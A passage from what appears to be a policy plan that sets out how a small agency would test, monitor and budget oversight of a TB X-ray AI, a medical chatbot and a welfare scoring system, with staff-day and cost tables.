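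In April and May, the agency reads the foreign evidence. It accepts WHO's review of the TB software's safety and a notified body's audit of how the company handles updates, if both cover the right product. For the chatbot, it accepts other countries' tests of whether the underlying model helps people make weapons, because those results don't depend much on where the user lives. It doesn't accept foreign figures for how many TB cases the software finds or how good the chatbot's medical answers are in the local language.

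Testing of three systems runs from June to October. At a clinic where 20% of patients have TB, 690 people get both an X-ray and a sputum test, which should yield 138 cases. To pass under the contract, a system must find at least 118 of them. A system that really finds 90% of cases would fail by chance in about 3% or 4% of such tests, and one that finds only 80% would pass in about 6%. The result applies to clinics, not to screening vans.

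For the chatbot, nurses write 1,000 questions, and two people grade each answer. They begin with 100 questions and stop if the answers are plainly dangerous. For the welfare score, the agency uses past records to calculate how many eligible families the system missed, overall and in each large group.

Four times a year, the staff check every system's version, complaints and reported incidents. Each month, they also rerun a fixed set of cases on the six most serious systems. If a result changes suddenly, the deployer goes back to the old version or to human decisions while the staff investigate.

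| Work | Calculation | Staff days |
|---|---|---|
| Register and sort | 40 systems × 2 days | 80 |
| Read foreign evidence | 6 × 10 days + 14 × 4 days | 116 |
| Local tests | 3 × 100 days | 300 |
| Quarterly checks | 40 × 4 × half a day | 80 |
| Monthly repeat tests | 6 × 12 × half a day | 36 |
| Incidents | 2 × 40 days | 80 |
| Help with contracts | 10 × 5 days | 50 |
| Training, management, reports and foreign contacts | Estimate | 200 |
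| Reserve | Remainder | 158 |
| Total | | 1,100 |

The money goes mostly on salaries:

| Item | Assumption | Cost (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5 × $30,000 | 150,000 |
| TB test | 690 people × $28 ($8 cartridge, $20 for the rest) | 19,320 |
| Chatbot test | About 317 hours of writing and grading at $15 | 4,750 |
| Computers and software | Estimate | 15,000 |
| Outside specialist | 30 days × $1,000 | 30,000 |
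| Travel | Estimate | 10,000 |
| Contingency | 10% | 22,907 |
| Total | | about 252,000 |

That total is about an eighth of India's initial allocation for trust and safety. If skilled staff cost twice as much, it rises to about $417,000, so it depends far more on the salary assumption than on the price of tests. The plan would fail if the agency could not hire a statistician, or if suppliers refused access to the three systems.

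At three tests a year, each of the six most serious systems gets a full local test every two years, which is slow for products that change several times a year. The monthly repeat tests are meant to catch large changes in between. If the agency had to make cuts, it should cut travel and some of the paperwork on low-risk systems before the monthly tests.

Funders could easily afford this. Three percent of their estimated annual spending on AI in development would be $10.5 million to $18 million, enough to fund about 40 to 70 agencies of this size.
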